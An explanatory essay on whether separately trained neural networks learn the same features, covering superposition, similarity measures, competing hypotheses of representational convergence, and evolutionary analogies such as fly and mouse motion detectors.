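# Do different neural networks learn the same features? The evidence from trained models and from the evolution of vision

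## What it means for two networks to share a feature

An artificial neural network learns a task from examples, and nobody specifies which properties of the examples it should detect. Even so, networks trained separately by different people often contain similar detectors. For instance, image classifiers nearly always develop edge detectors in their first layer. Distantly related animals also have similar detectors for edges, motion and colour. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, universality is the claim that different networks form the same features and the same circuits built from them.

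*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) presents universality, the idea that different networks learn analogous features, as a deliberately speculative claim. It compares the stakes to those of anatomy. If every species had a completely unrelated anatomy, researchers might seriously study only humans and a few domestic animals. Similarly, if universality is mostly false, interpretability researchers would have to study a handful of important models one at a time. Testing the claim requires some agreement on what counts as the same feature, and researchers have used that phrase for several quite different findings.

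### Units, features and directions

A network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. A procedure called the optimiser then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data. In a layer with *n* units, the activations for each input are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the arrangement of these points is the layer's representation.

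A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest case, one unit represents the feature, and that unit's activation rises when the image contains, say, a curve at a certain angle. More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which means a weighted sum of the activations of several units. A single unit corresponds to the direction along its own axis. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, however, that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

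In the study of vision, a neuron or unit's receptive field is the part of the image it responds to and the pattern it responds to there. A Gabor filter is a small striped patch that fades at its borders (mathematically, a wave multiplied by a bell curve), and it responds to an edge or grating at one orientation. Many cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals have receptive fields of roughly this shape. Olah and colleagues treat it as common knowledge that vision models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer.

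A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them to carry out a computation. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, Olah and colleagues found units that detect curves and worked out from the weights how they do it. Each curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors placed along the arc, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation.

### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

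Many units are harder to describe. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether some subtle common property explained this, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the unit strongly. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit does respond to separate things. Such units are usually called polysemantic.

A unit can respond to more than one feature merely because of the choice of axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that lie along the axes of two units. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both, although the features are still at right angles and no information is lost.

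In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units. A space of *n* dimensions can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. It illustrates the error this introduces with five features in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading off one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the other also has a component in that direction. The error does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

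Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example of how a network can undo the mixing. The network stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in one number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. Since *h* is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is, a pair of ReLUs can separate them. The method fails only when both are present and cancel. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, the ReLUs recover a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when *p* is 0.01. A linear readout recovers at most half. A linear test that fails to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

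*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small trained networks adopt such arrangements and represent more features as the features become rarer. Olah and colleagues saw something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer has a unit that specifically detects cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer to separate the mixture. Its encoder turns each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each entry in the list and approximates the original activations by adding up the directions whose entries are not zero. Researchers train it to rebuild the activations accurately with few nonzero entries, in the hope that each entry will stand for one feature. But an entry is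 best treated as a hypothesis about a feature, for reasons that Shi and colleagues collect. A sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several entries, and versions whose directions hardly move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Grades of sameness

Suppose researchers show the same inputs to two networks and record one layer of each. The layers can agree in the following ways.

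| What matches | What may still differ | What a match supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same unit | The order of the units | Both networks give this property a unit of its own |
| The same direction | Which units carry the feature, and in what mixture | Both networks represent this property as a distinct quantity |
| The same subspace | Which directions inside it matter, and how much each varies | A linear readout can extract the same information from both |
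| The same pattern of distances | The orientation of the whole space | Both networks place the same inputs close together and far apart |
| The same nearest neighbours | All the larger distances | Both networks form the same small groups of inputs |

For units, the standard method pairs each unit in one network with the unit in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly. This test is lenient because a network can match another perfectly by containing a partner for each of its units, whatever other units it has. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, construct two small networks that each score a perfect 1 against a third, larger network but score 0 against each other. Their own method avoids this by making every unit in both networks count equally. Olah and colleagues raise another problem, which is that two units can correlate strongly and still detect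 different features. For example, the activations of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector will rise and fall together on most photographs.

To compare directions, researchers can match the entries of two sparse autoencoders instead of the raw units. Comparing subspaces is a looser standard, requiring only that some linear map turns one set of activations into the other. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report the argument for this standard in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, which is that the next layer could undo any invertible linear map without changing what the network does. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) raises a practical objection. When a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, any measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives every representation the same score, so it cannot distinguish a trained layer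 from noise. Such a measure also gives a direction along which the inputs barely vary the same weight as one that dominates the layer.

Distance scores and shared-neighbour scores each summarise a whole layer in one number. The best-known distance score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The table orders the measures from strict to loose by how much a good score establishes, but this order does not always hold. For example, if every distance matched exactly, one layer would be a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, so the subspaces would match too. Real scores fall short of that, and a distance score of 0.8 does not identify any feature that the two networks share.

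These comparisons don't show whether two networks run the same algorithm, because they measure only activations, not how the network produces or uses them. Klabunde and colleagues note that networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations. Two networks could also compute the same feature in different ways. Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard, which is to find matching features over several layers of several models and then show that the same structure of weights connects them in each. Another test is to change the feature inside both networks and check whether their behaviour shifts in the same way. Only evidence of this sort can justify concluding that an explanation of how one network works also explains the other.

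### Two layers that differ by a rotation

A small example shows how far the grades can come apart. Layer A has two units, whose activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Say that *a*₁ measures fur in the image and *a*₂ shiny metal. Layer B, in another network, has the same two axes turned by 45 degrees:

*b*₁ = (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/√2  and  *b*₂ = (*a*₂ − *a*₁)/√2

An image at (3, 1) in A is at (2.83, −1.41) in B, and an image at (1, 1) in A is at (1.41, 0) in B. The two images are 2 apart in both layers. Any other pair is also the same distance apart in A as in B, because the cross terms cancel when the squared differences are added. Every measure that compares the layers by distances or neighbours therefore gives A and B a perfect score.

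Matching the units gives a different answer. The covariance of *a*₁ and *b*₁ is the common variance divided by √2, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three pairings have correlations of the same size, one of them negative. The best match in B therefore accounts for only half the variance of A's fur unit, and B has no fur unit of its own.

One can recover fur perfectly from B, as (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/√2, but one can recover any other mixture of fur and metal just as well. B therefore has a fur feature only if something singles out the fur direction. If most images contain neither fur nor metal and few contain both, the points lie mainly along two lines, and a sparse autoencoder has a good chance of finding the same lines in both layers. If the two quantities are independent and each follows a bell curve, the cloud of points is round, and the activations give no reason to prefer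 A's axes to B's. One would then have to look at how later layers use the activations.

The gap widens with more dimensions. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show that when a unit mixes *n* features evenly, its correlation with a unit devoted to one of them is 1/√*n*, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.1 for a hundred. They then trained pairs of toy networks, differing only in their seed, to represent 64 rare features with 8, 16 or 32 units. Even for the features that both networks had kept, almost every unit's best match scored below 0.5. Replacing the units with the entries of sparse autoencoders raised the agreement sharply at 16 and 32 units. At 8 units the agreement fell, probably because the two networks had kept rather different features.

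So unit matching can understate agreement, but individual units matter as well as the overall geometry. Khosla and Williams found that individual units match across networks more often than they would by chance, even in deep layers, which would not happen if each network settled on a random rotation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives a likely reason. Functions such as the ReLU act on each unit separately, so what a network can do with a direction depends on whether it lies along a unit's axis.

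### Homology, convergence and parallelism

Evolutionary biologists classify similarities by their origin. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. Parallelism falls between the two, because the traits arise separately but from the same inherited developmental machinery. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, trace this criterion of shared machinery to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. They prefer to call parallelism convergence too, partly because nobody has settled whether the machinery must involve the same mutation, the same gene or only the same pathway.

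The eyes of squid and vertebrates are the textbook example of convergent evolution. Both work like a camera, with a lens that focuses an image onto a retina, but the last common ancestor of the two groups had no image-forming eye (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*). Their retinas are also built differently. Light reaches the squid's photoreceptors directly, but in vertebrates it first crosses several layers of cells. The vertebrate retina also contains neurons that process the signal, while the squid retina has only photoreceptors and supporting cells, and the processing happens in the brain's optic lobes.

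The genes complicate this picture because *Pax6* helps build both eyes. *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* describes how the discovery of such shared genes changed the view of eyes as a plain case of convergence. McCune and Schimenti (2012), in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, answer that *Pax6* is older than either eye and that each lineage recruited it independently, so the gene is homologous even though the camera eye is not. They call this reuse of old shared parts in newer structures deep homology. The shared parts may include cells, since Gavriouchkina and colleagues suggest that the common ancestor already had two types of photoreceptor and two populations of neurons from which both visual systems evolved. Any claim of homology or convergence therefore has to specify whether it concerns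 genes, cells or whole eyes.

Separately trained networks have no literal ancestor, unlike a fine-tuned copy, which inherits its weights from the original. The counterpart to common ancestry is whatever their makers gave to both networks, chiefly the architecture, the training data and the optimiser. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) draws a similar analogy, comparing architecture and much of the initialisation to genetic inheritance, and training to experience. It adds that today's architectures have survived a selection process, since researchers discarded the ones that worked badly.

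Much of the evidence for universality comes from networks that are closely related by this standard. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared networks that had the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, differing only in their random initialization. It found a shared core of features and some rare features that appeared in one network but not another. The shared core counts as parallelism under Gould's test. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) observes that comparison methods tend to rate networks with the same data, architecture and training procedure as more alike than networks trained on different datasets. We would expect this if part of the agreement comes from what the networks have in common at the start. A case comparable to the squid eye would need networks that differ in data, architecture and training procedure.

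Training data fits the analogy least well. An animal's lineage adapts to a visible world that no ancestor chose, whereas a network adapts to a training set that people put together. Two networks trained on ImageNet are both exposed to the regularities of natural scenes and the habits of the people who took and labelled the photographs.

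## Three explanations of why features recur

Suppose two separately trained image classifiers both contain a unit that detects curves. Perhaps curves are part of the best description of the visible world, so any network that learns enough about images will detect them. Perhaps the two networks had similar tasks and resources, and detecting curves is a good solution under those conditions. Or the networks may have had too much in common from the start for their agreement to mean much, or the method of comparison may make most networks look alike.

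Different features may have different explanations, but the explanations conflict over what would happen to the agreement between networks if the training data, architecture or task changed. Strong universality is the claim that all sufficiently capable networks form the same features and circuits, whatever their architecture, data and task. Weak universality is the claim that networks with similar tasks and resources reach the same general kind of solution, though the particular features and circuits may vary. Olah and colleagues also allow for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer from one model to the next and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

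### One best description

Olah and colleagues start from the first layer, where vision networks learn Gabor filters. They argue that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be odd for networks to share features only in the first layer. And if networks share features across several consecutive layers, it would be natural for the same weights to connect those features. In the strongest version of the claim, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in each new model.

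This comparison implies more than the one with anatomy. Chemical elements are the same everywhere because of physics, whereas animals have many of the same organs because they inherited them. Features that networks shared the way animals share organs would be just as useful to interpretability researchers, but their recurrence would not show that they are the only good ones. Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features recur in several vision architectures and did not know whether this was typical.

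Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader claim about whole representations in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are shadows of the same scene, and a vision model and a language model could both come to represent that scene.

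Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Each additional task or training example rules out some representations, so fewer remain that can handle all of them. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to a great many tasks at once.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to reach it.
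- **Simplicity.** A large network could also fit the same data in needlessly complicated ways. But trained networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency grows with size.

The capacity argument assumes there is a single best representation, and much of the dispute is about whether there is one. The argument from many tasks doesn't assume this, but it only applies to tasks the networks share.

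### A world in which convergence follows

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which they can derive the convergence. The world is a sequence of separate events. Each kind of observation, such as pictures or words, gives every event a label of its own, so that no two events look alike and no information is lost. A network then learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. This is called contrastive learning. For the best possible network, the dot product of the representations of *a* and *b* is

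⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ] + constant

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of *a* and *b*. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information, and it measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If lightning and thunder each make up 10% of observations, the pair (lightning, thunder) would make up 1% of nearby pairs by chance. If it makes up 4% instead, the pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39.

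Changing the labels does not change how often events occur together. A network trained on pictures of the events and another trained on words for them will therefore arrive at the same number for every pair, apart from an added constant. The constant may differ between the networks, but it cancels when one computes distances, so both networks place the events at the same distances from one another.

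This result is stronger for distances than for features. As the fur and metal example showed, layers that agree on every distance can still differ by a rotation, so even in the idealised world something else would have to lead both networks to use the same directions.

Real observations also lose information. Huh and colleagues note that words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. They suggest that in such cases models can agree only up to a limit set by the information the two kinds of data share and by each model's capacity. They also exempt special-purpose systems, since a program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

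The computer scientist Alexei Efros thinks these exceptions matter more than the rule. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), he notes that a popular test set pairs Wikipedia pictures with captions that contain very similar information by design, whereas most data has features that are hard to translate. Phillip Isola, the senior member of Huh's team, replies that scientists look for universals and that the similarities explain more than the differences.

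### What would the networks be converging on?

Some critics accept that networks' representations agree but question the claim that they converge on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. The derivation above partly answers this objection by specifying which distances the networks would end up with, but only for the idealised world.

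Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish two readings of the hypothesis. The modest reading is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations, and the ambitious one is that they recover the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to argue that agreement between networks cannot support the ambitious reading. An internal state that becomes active when a dog is present also becomes active when a certain pattern of light arrives, and in poor light a horse may activate it too. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs, the light pattern or dogs-or-horses-in-the-dark. A matching state in a second network would be just as ambiguous. Resolving the ambiguity would require finding out how later parts of the network use the state and how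 that use contributes to success or failure at a task.

A catalogue of features that recur in every capable model would be valuable for interpretability whether or not those features mirror reality.

Any version of the one-best-description view also has to account for the features that two networks don't share. Huh and colleagues link their hypothesis to the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all networks that perform well represent the world alike, just as all happy families are alike in Tolstoy's novel. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that if this applies to the separate dimensions of a representation, whatever two systems do not share must be noise or error. This is a risky claim, because it implies that the differences between good networks should have no pattern and should shrink as the networks improve.

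### Hard tasks and few solutions

In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which is related to the argument from many tasks but more precise. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so the more alike any two solutions will be. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned a version of this principle into theorems. Unlike the derivation by Huh and colleagues, these theorems concern individual units.

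In the fur and metal example, layer B has the same axes as layer A, turned by 45 degrees. If we treat the numbers in both layers as the sums before the ReLU, each layer is an exact linear copy of the other at that point. Two inputs at (1, −1) and (−1, −1) in A's coordinates are at (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0) in B's. The ReLU moves them to (1, 0) and (0, 0) in A, but to (0, 0) in both cases in B. B has lost a distinction that A keeps, and no later layer can restore it. If the task depends on what the ReLU does to these units, and the next layers of the two networks are again linear copies of each other, then B's axes cannot differ from A's by such a rotation.

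Yamins and Nayebi proved the general version. Suppose two networks match up to a linear map at two successive layers, both measured before the nonlinear function. Then every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task uses has its own partner in the other network, identical except for scale. The share of units with a partner is at least *m*/*d*, where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number of working nonlinear units a network of that design needs to solve the task. For instance, if a task needs at least 600 of a layer's 768 units, at least 78% of the layer's units must have partners. In this framework, *m* measures how hard the task is.

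A second theorem explains why the layers would match up to a linear map in the first place. If two networks match this way in a layer near the output, and neither has redundant units, then their units also match in the layer before, and so on back through the network. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. Exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the unit-by-unit result applies to the components that process information within each layer, but not to the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. A search for matching units there could therefore miss them.

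How far this applies to real networks depends on conditions that nobody has checked. The theorem assumes that the networks have no redundant units and that training does not favour the exceptional weights. Yamins and Nayebi have not measured *m*/*d*, but they guess that it is often moderate or high, because larger models keep improving, which suggests that the extra units do useful work. The guarantee also weakens when the agreement near the output is only approximate, since the bound multiplies the squared error by a constant for each layer it crosses. The constants for real architectures are unknown, but if the error could double at every layer, the squared error could be 4,096 times as large after six layers.

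Even if every condition held, the theorems would apply only to two solutions to the same task. They would be true in a world with no single best description, provided that both networks had to produce the same outputs. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish this case from the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns networks with different tasks in a common world, and they expect the guaranteed agreement there to be much lower. Someone who attributes agreement to shared pressures could therefore accept all of the theorems and say that the networks agree because they were given the same task.

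### Similar pressures, similar solutions

*Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees can't see red, but they see ultraviolet markings on flowers that humans miss. Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to artificial networks, whose Umwelt depends on their architecture, training data and objectives. They hypothesize that two systems share representations to the extent that they have similar inputs, outputs, goals and limits.

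On this view, a good representation is a compromise, and more detail is not always better. Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that the human brain would have to be about ten times as large to process the whole visual field as sharply as its centre. An animal dodging a fast predator may do better with a quick, blurry signal than a slow, sharp one. Similarly, a network that distinguishes dog breeds and one that finds tumours detect different things, but neither has a better model of the world.

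The hypothesis allows for some features that all animals share. Vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, for example. It differs from strong universality on how common and important such features are, and on what explains them. Bosch and colleagues expect some systems to share some representations, and they expect the differences to be systematic. They give the example of the Bogong moth, which has visual neurons that work as a star compass. It would be strange to treat these neurons as an error that further improvement would remove. Similarly, they doubt that a bee with a larger brain and more data would develop human representations.

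One explanation is that today's networks agree because they were developed under similar conditions. People took the photographs, named the categories and chose objectives that suit human purposes. Designers of many architectures also borrowed ideas from human vision. The networks may therefore belong to one cluster of systems suited to a human-like Umwelt, and researchers have hardly looked outside it.

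This account can explain almost any result after the fact by attributing similarities between systems to shared pressures and differences to different pressures. It becomes testable only when someone specifies the relevant pressures before comparing the systems. Bosch and colleagues propose something close to this. They suggest training networks with data, objectives and architectures increasingly unlike the human case to find where the agreement ends. If it never ended, strong universality would be the better explanation.

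The 2026 forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* reaches a similar position about abstractions, the simplified concepts that a mind or network uses in place of full detail. Its analogy is the body shape that sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved separately because all three had to move fast through water. The shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have no spine, look quite different even though they hunt in the same water. The author expects abstractions, too, to recur reliably under some conditions and fail to appear when a condition changes.

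The most general pressure the post describes is compression. A complete physical description of an apple would take roughly 10²⁵ quantities, but describing it as a single object takes only a few, such as its position and momentum. Every system with limited computing power benefits from this compression, so the author expects nearly all of them to represent objects. Systems must have more in common to share other abstractions. Aliens would probably have arithmetic and geometry, and if they lived at roughly our scale, they might also have concepts of containers and obstacles. They would learn the concepts of chairs, money and promises only by studying humans.

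The post contrasts this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself supports compact summaries, as temperature summarises a gas, and that many different minds will find and use them. The author accepts that minds converge but denies that this proves the summaries exist in the world, since similar learners might agree because of what they have in common. In one of the post's examples, ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs but not about slightly altered ones, and changing how the classifiers process images reduces the disagreement. The author's larger concern is the concept of goodness. If a language model's version of it matches the human one only under the conditions of its training, the two could differ when much depends on them.

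Several commenters thought the contrast was less clear than the post suggests. One argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, apply to practically every learner, so what all learners converge on may be the same as what the world makes natural. This commenter expected even agents with different senses to share many abstractions. This is the best reply to the shared-pressures view in the discussion, because it makes the dispute about how much of a network's structure comes from universal pressures and how much from local ones.

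Another exchange was about whether natural categories exist. People often think of categories as clusters of similar things, and similarity depends on the measurements one chooses. Colours that are close together when described by red, green and blue content may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. One commenter concluded that natural categories would require a naturally correct set of measurements, and that nobody has shown there is one. Another replied with an example in which points are drawn from two overlapping sources and then smoothly distorted until no clusters are visible. The shortest description of the points still involves two sources, and this remains true under almost any reversible change of coordinates. The example shows that a category can survive a change of measurements, but not that a network with limited resources would find it.

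### Shared origins and the choice of measure

No single paper sets out the sceptical explanation. Most of the networks in these comparisons are related, so on this view much of their agreement is parallelism. The relatedness also extends across laboratories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason like people, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available chips.

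Some agreement doesn't require learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that for networks with random features, convergence follows from the law of large numbers. In a layer of *n* units with random weights, the similarity between two images is the average, over all units, of the product of each unit's responses to the two images. As *n* grows, this average settles on a value that depends on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, but not on the seed. The typical error shrinks as 1/√*n*, so with 10,000 units it is a hundredth of the variation between single units. Two such layers would get a nearly perfect score for matching distances, even though neither had learned anything and no unit in one resembled a unit in the other.

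Similarly, Yamins and Nayebi mention that untrained networks with good architectures often predict the responses of real neurons well above chance, although trained networks usually do better.

The method of comparison can make systems look more alike than they are. Bosch and colleagues warn that fitting many adjustable weights to map one system onto another may hide important differences. Averaging a score over many images or brain areas can hide them too. Landau and Keren cite *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which attributes part of the reported convergence to chance matches that become more common as models grow.

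None of this rules out real convergence. For instance, shared origins cannot easily explain agreement between a vision model and a language model, if that agreement persists under the right controls. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about universality, say that nobody fully knows how far it extends or in which settings it occurs.

### Replaying the tape

Biologists have argued over the same problem for decades. Gould thought that if the tape of life were rewound to the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, and played again, the result would be radically different. He believed that luck largely decided which early animal body plans survived, and that everything afterwards had to build on the survivors. Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, he argues that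 life on earth has a finite set of niches, each with a finite number of engineering solutions, so evolution repeats itself.

Conway Morris's side relies on convergent evolution. We have only one history of life to study, but if eyes or flippers evolved many times within it, each occasion resembles a repeat of the same experiment. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, agree that convergence can provide such repeats under the right conditions, but they object that advocates of this argument count every case as equally good evidence.

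They call an outcome radically contingent if it depends on events that most alternative histories would lack, and robust if very different histories would still lead to it. Evolution might show both patterns, repeating itself within a large group of animals because its members inherited the same body plan, but varying unpredictably between groups. Marsupial and placental mammals each produced sabre-toothed predators, for example, but both started with a mammalian skull. If mammalian skulls were an accident, so were sabre teeth, however many times they evolved. Gould's theory predicts this kind of repetition.

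*Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports that similar traits in different species have often come from independent mutations in the same genes. This could mean that evolution is predictable in general, or only that it is predictable among species that inherited those genes from a common ancestor.

An outcome is contingent or robust only relative to some starting point, so two networks are independent replications only with respect to what differs between them. If a thousand networks differ only in their seed, their agreement shows only that the seed did not matter. Testing whether a feature depends on the architecture or the training data requires networks that differ in that respect. This matters for the Platonic hypothesis. As Quanta Magazine explains, better networks trained on the same data may agree more because they have all learned the quirks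 of that dataset. Agreement across datasets is stronger evidence about the world, and agreement between networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text is stronger still.

Two further conditions follow from the sceptical explanation. The agreement must exceed what the same measure gives for untrained networks and for chance matches, and the test inputs must not themselves create the agreement, as Efros suspects captioned pictures do.

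Researchers who study networks have an advantage over Gould, who could only imagine his experiment. They can rerun training as often as they can afford, change one condition at a time and record every weight and activation. Animals offer something that networks lack, which is separate histories hundreds of millions of years long in bodies that nobody designed. The explanations lead to different expectations about both kinds of evidence:

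| Question | One best description | Shared pressures | Shared origins and measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why do distant animals have similar edge and motion detectors? | Good vision leads to them from any starting point | They arise where animals have similar tasks and limits | They depend on inherited cells, genes or development |
| How does colour vision vary between species? | Better colour vision approaches a common code | The code varies with habitat, behaviour and cost | The code follows ancestry more closely than habitat |
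| Which features do vision networks share? | Most of them, across architectures and datasets | Those that suit the data and tasks they have in common | Many within a family of networks, few outside it |
| Does agreement grow with scale? | Yes, even between pictures and text, and it survives controls | Yes, where data and tasks overlap, up to a limit | Much of the growth disappears under controls |
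| Do language models share algorithms? | Yes, including the same features and circuits | They share general strategies, with varying details | Mainly when their data and design are alike |
| Do interpretability findings carry over? | To any sufficiently capable model | To models with similar training and purposes | To close relatives, with fresh checks for the rest |
| What happens on unusual inputs? | Capable networks still agree | Networks diverge where training put no pressure on them | Relatives make the same mistakes and unrelated networks make different ones |
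| What are the remaining differences? | Errors without a pattern, which shrink with improvement | Systematic adaptations, which persist | Traces of architecture, data and seed |

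## Did animals evolve edge and motion detectors independently?

Flies and mice both have neurons that respond strongly when an edge moves in one direction and weakly or not at all when it moves the opposite way. The last common ancestor of the two animals lived about 550 million years ago. If each lineage evolved these neurons separately, they are an independent replication of the kind that comparisons between artificial networks usually lack. If both animals inherited them from that ancestor, the resemblance is homology and gives little support to the idea that any good visual system will evolve them. Motion detectors are the best place to start because researchers have traced much of their wiring in both animals.

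### How a delay reveals direction

A photoreceptor measures brightness at one point, so its signal is the same whether a spot of light crosses that point from the left or from the right. Detecting direction takes at least two receptors. Suppose receptor A points 5 degrees to the left of receptor B. A's signal takes 50 milliseconds to reach a third cell, B's signal arrives at once, and the third cell responds strongly only when both signals arrive together. The times below are in milliseconds from the moment the spot reaches its first receptor.

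| Motion of the spot | A's delayed signal arrives | B's signal arrives | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rightward, 100 degrees per second | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Rightward, 50 degrees per second | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Rightward, 200 degrees per second | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Leftward, 100 degrees per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The signals coincide when the spot takes exactly 50 milliseconds to get from A to B, so the detector responds best to rightward motion at 5/0.05 = 100 degrees per second. Signals in real neurons last for a while and overlap, so a real detector would respond to a range of speeds around that value.

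The last step has to be nonlinear. If the third cell only added up its inputs over time, the total would be the same for both directions. The order of the two signals matters if the cell multiplies them, or if it responds only above a threshold that one signal can't reach alone.

This design also causes a characteristic error, in which the detector responds to a repeating pattern moving in the wrong direction. When narrow bright stripes 7.5 degrees apart move left at 50 degrees per second, a stripe passes B every 150 milliseconds and reaches A 100 milliseconds later. The next stripe therefore reaches B 50 milliseconds after the previous one passed A, and the detector responds at full strength even though the stripes are moving left.

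*Visual Circuits for Direction Selectivity* (Mauss, Vlasits and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions of this delay-and-compare mechanism. In the version above, which Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed in 1956 from work on a weevil, one signal enhances the other. Barlow and Levick proposed a version for the rabbit retina in 1965 in which one signal suppresses the other. With the same two receptors, A would excite the third cell at once and B would inhibit it after 50 milliseconds. For a spot moving left at 100 degrees per second, the inhibition arrives at the same time as A's excitation and cancels it. For a spot moving right, the inhibition arrives 100 milliseconds after the excitation, too late to cancel it.

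Any neuron that detects the direction of motion needs inputs from different places, some asymmetry between them and a nonlinear step. So it isn't very surprising that the detectors in flies and mice both have these features. We learn more by comparing the parts of the design that could have been different.

### The fly and the mouse

Borst and Helmstaedter (2015), in *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision*, list three similarities between flies and mammals. Both have an ON pathway, which responds when a point gets brighter, and an OFF pathway, which responds when it gets darker, and both compute motion separately in each. Within each pathway, the circuit compares signals with different timing. The two pathways then converge at the next synapse onto four groups of neurons, one each for motion to the right, to the left, up and down.

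Three groups of broadly tuned neurons, with preferred directions 120 degrees apart, could represent every direction of motion, so a circuit doesn't need exactly four. It also doesn't have to separate brightening from darkening before it compares receptors. These two similarities are therefore better evidence of a common solution than the use of a delay.

In the fly, the first neurons to signal the direction of motion are T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5 cells, which respond to moving dark edges. *A common evolutionary origin for the ON- and OFF-edge motion detection pathways* (Shinomiya, Takemura and colleagues, 2015) reviews the evidence on them. Each type has four subtypes, one per direction, and each subtype sends its output to its own layer of a brain region called the lobula plate. Large neurons there collect motion signals from a wide area of the visual field.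 Blocking T4 impairs these large neurons' responses to bright edges, blocking T5 impairs their responses to dark edges, and blocking both abolishes their responses to motion.

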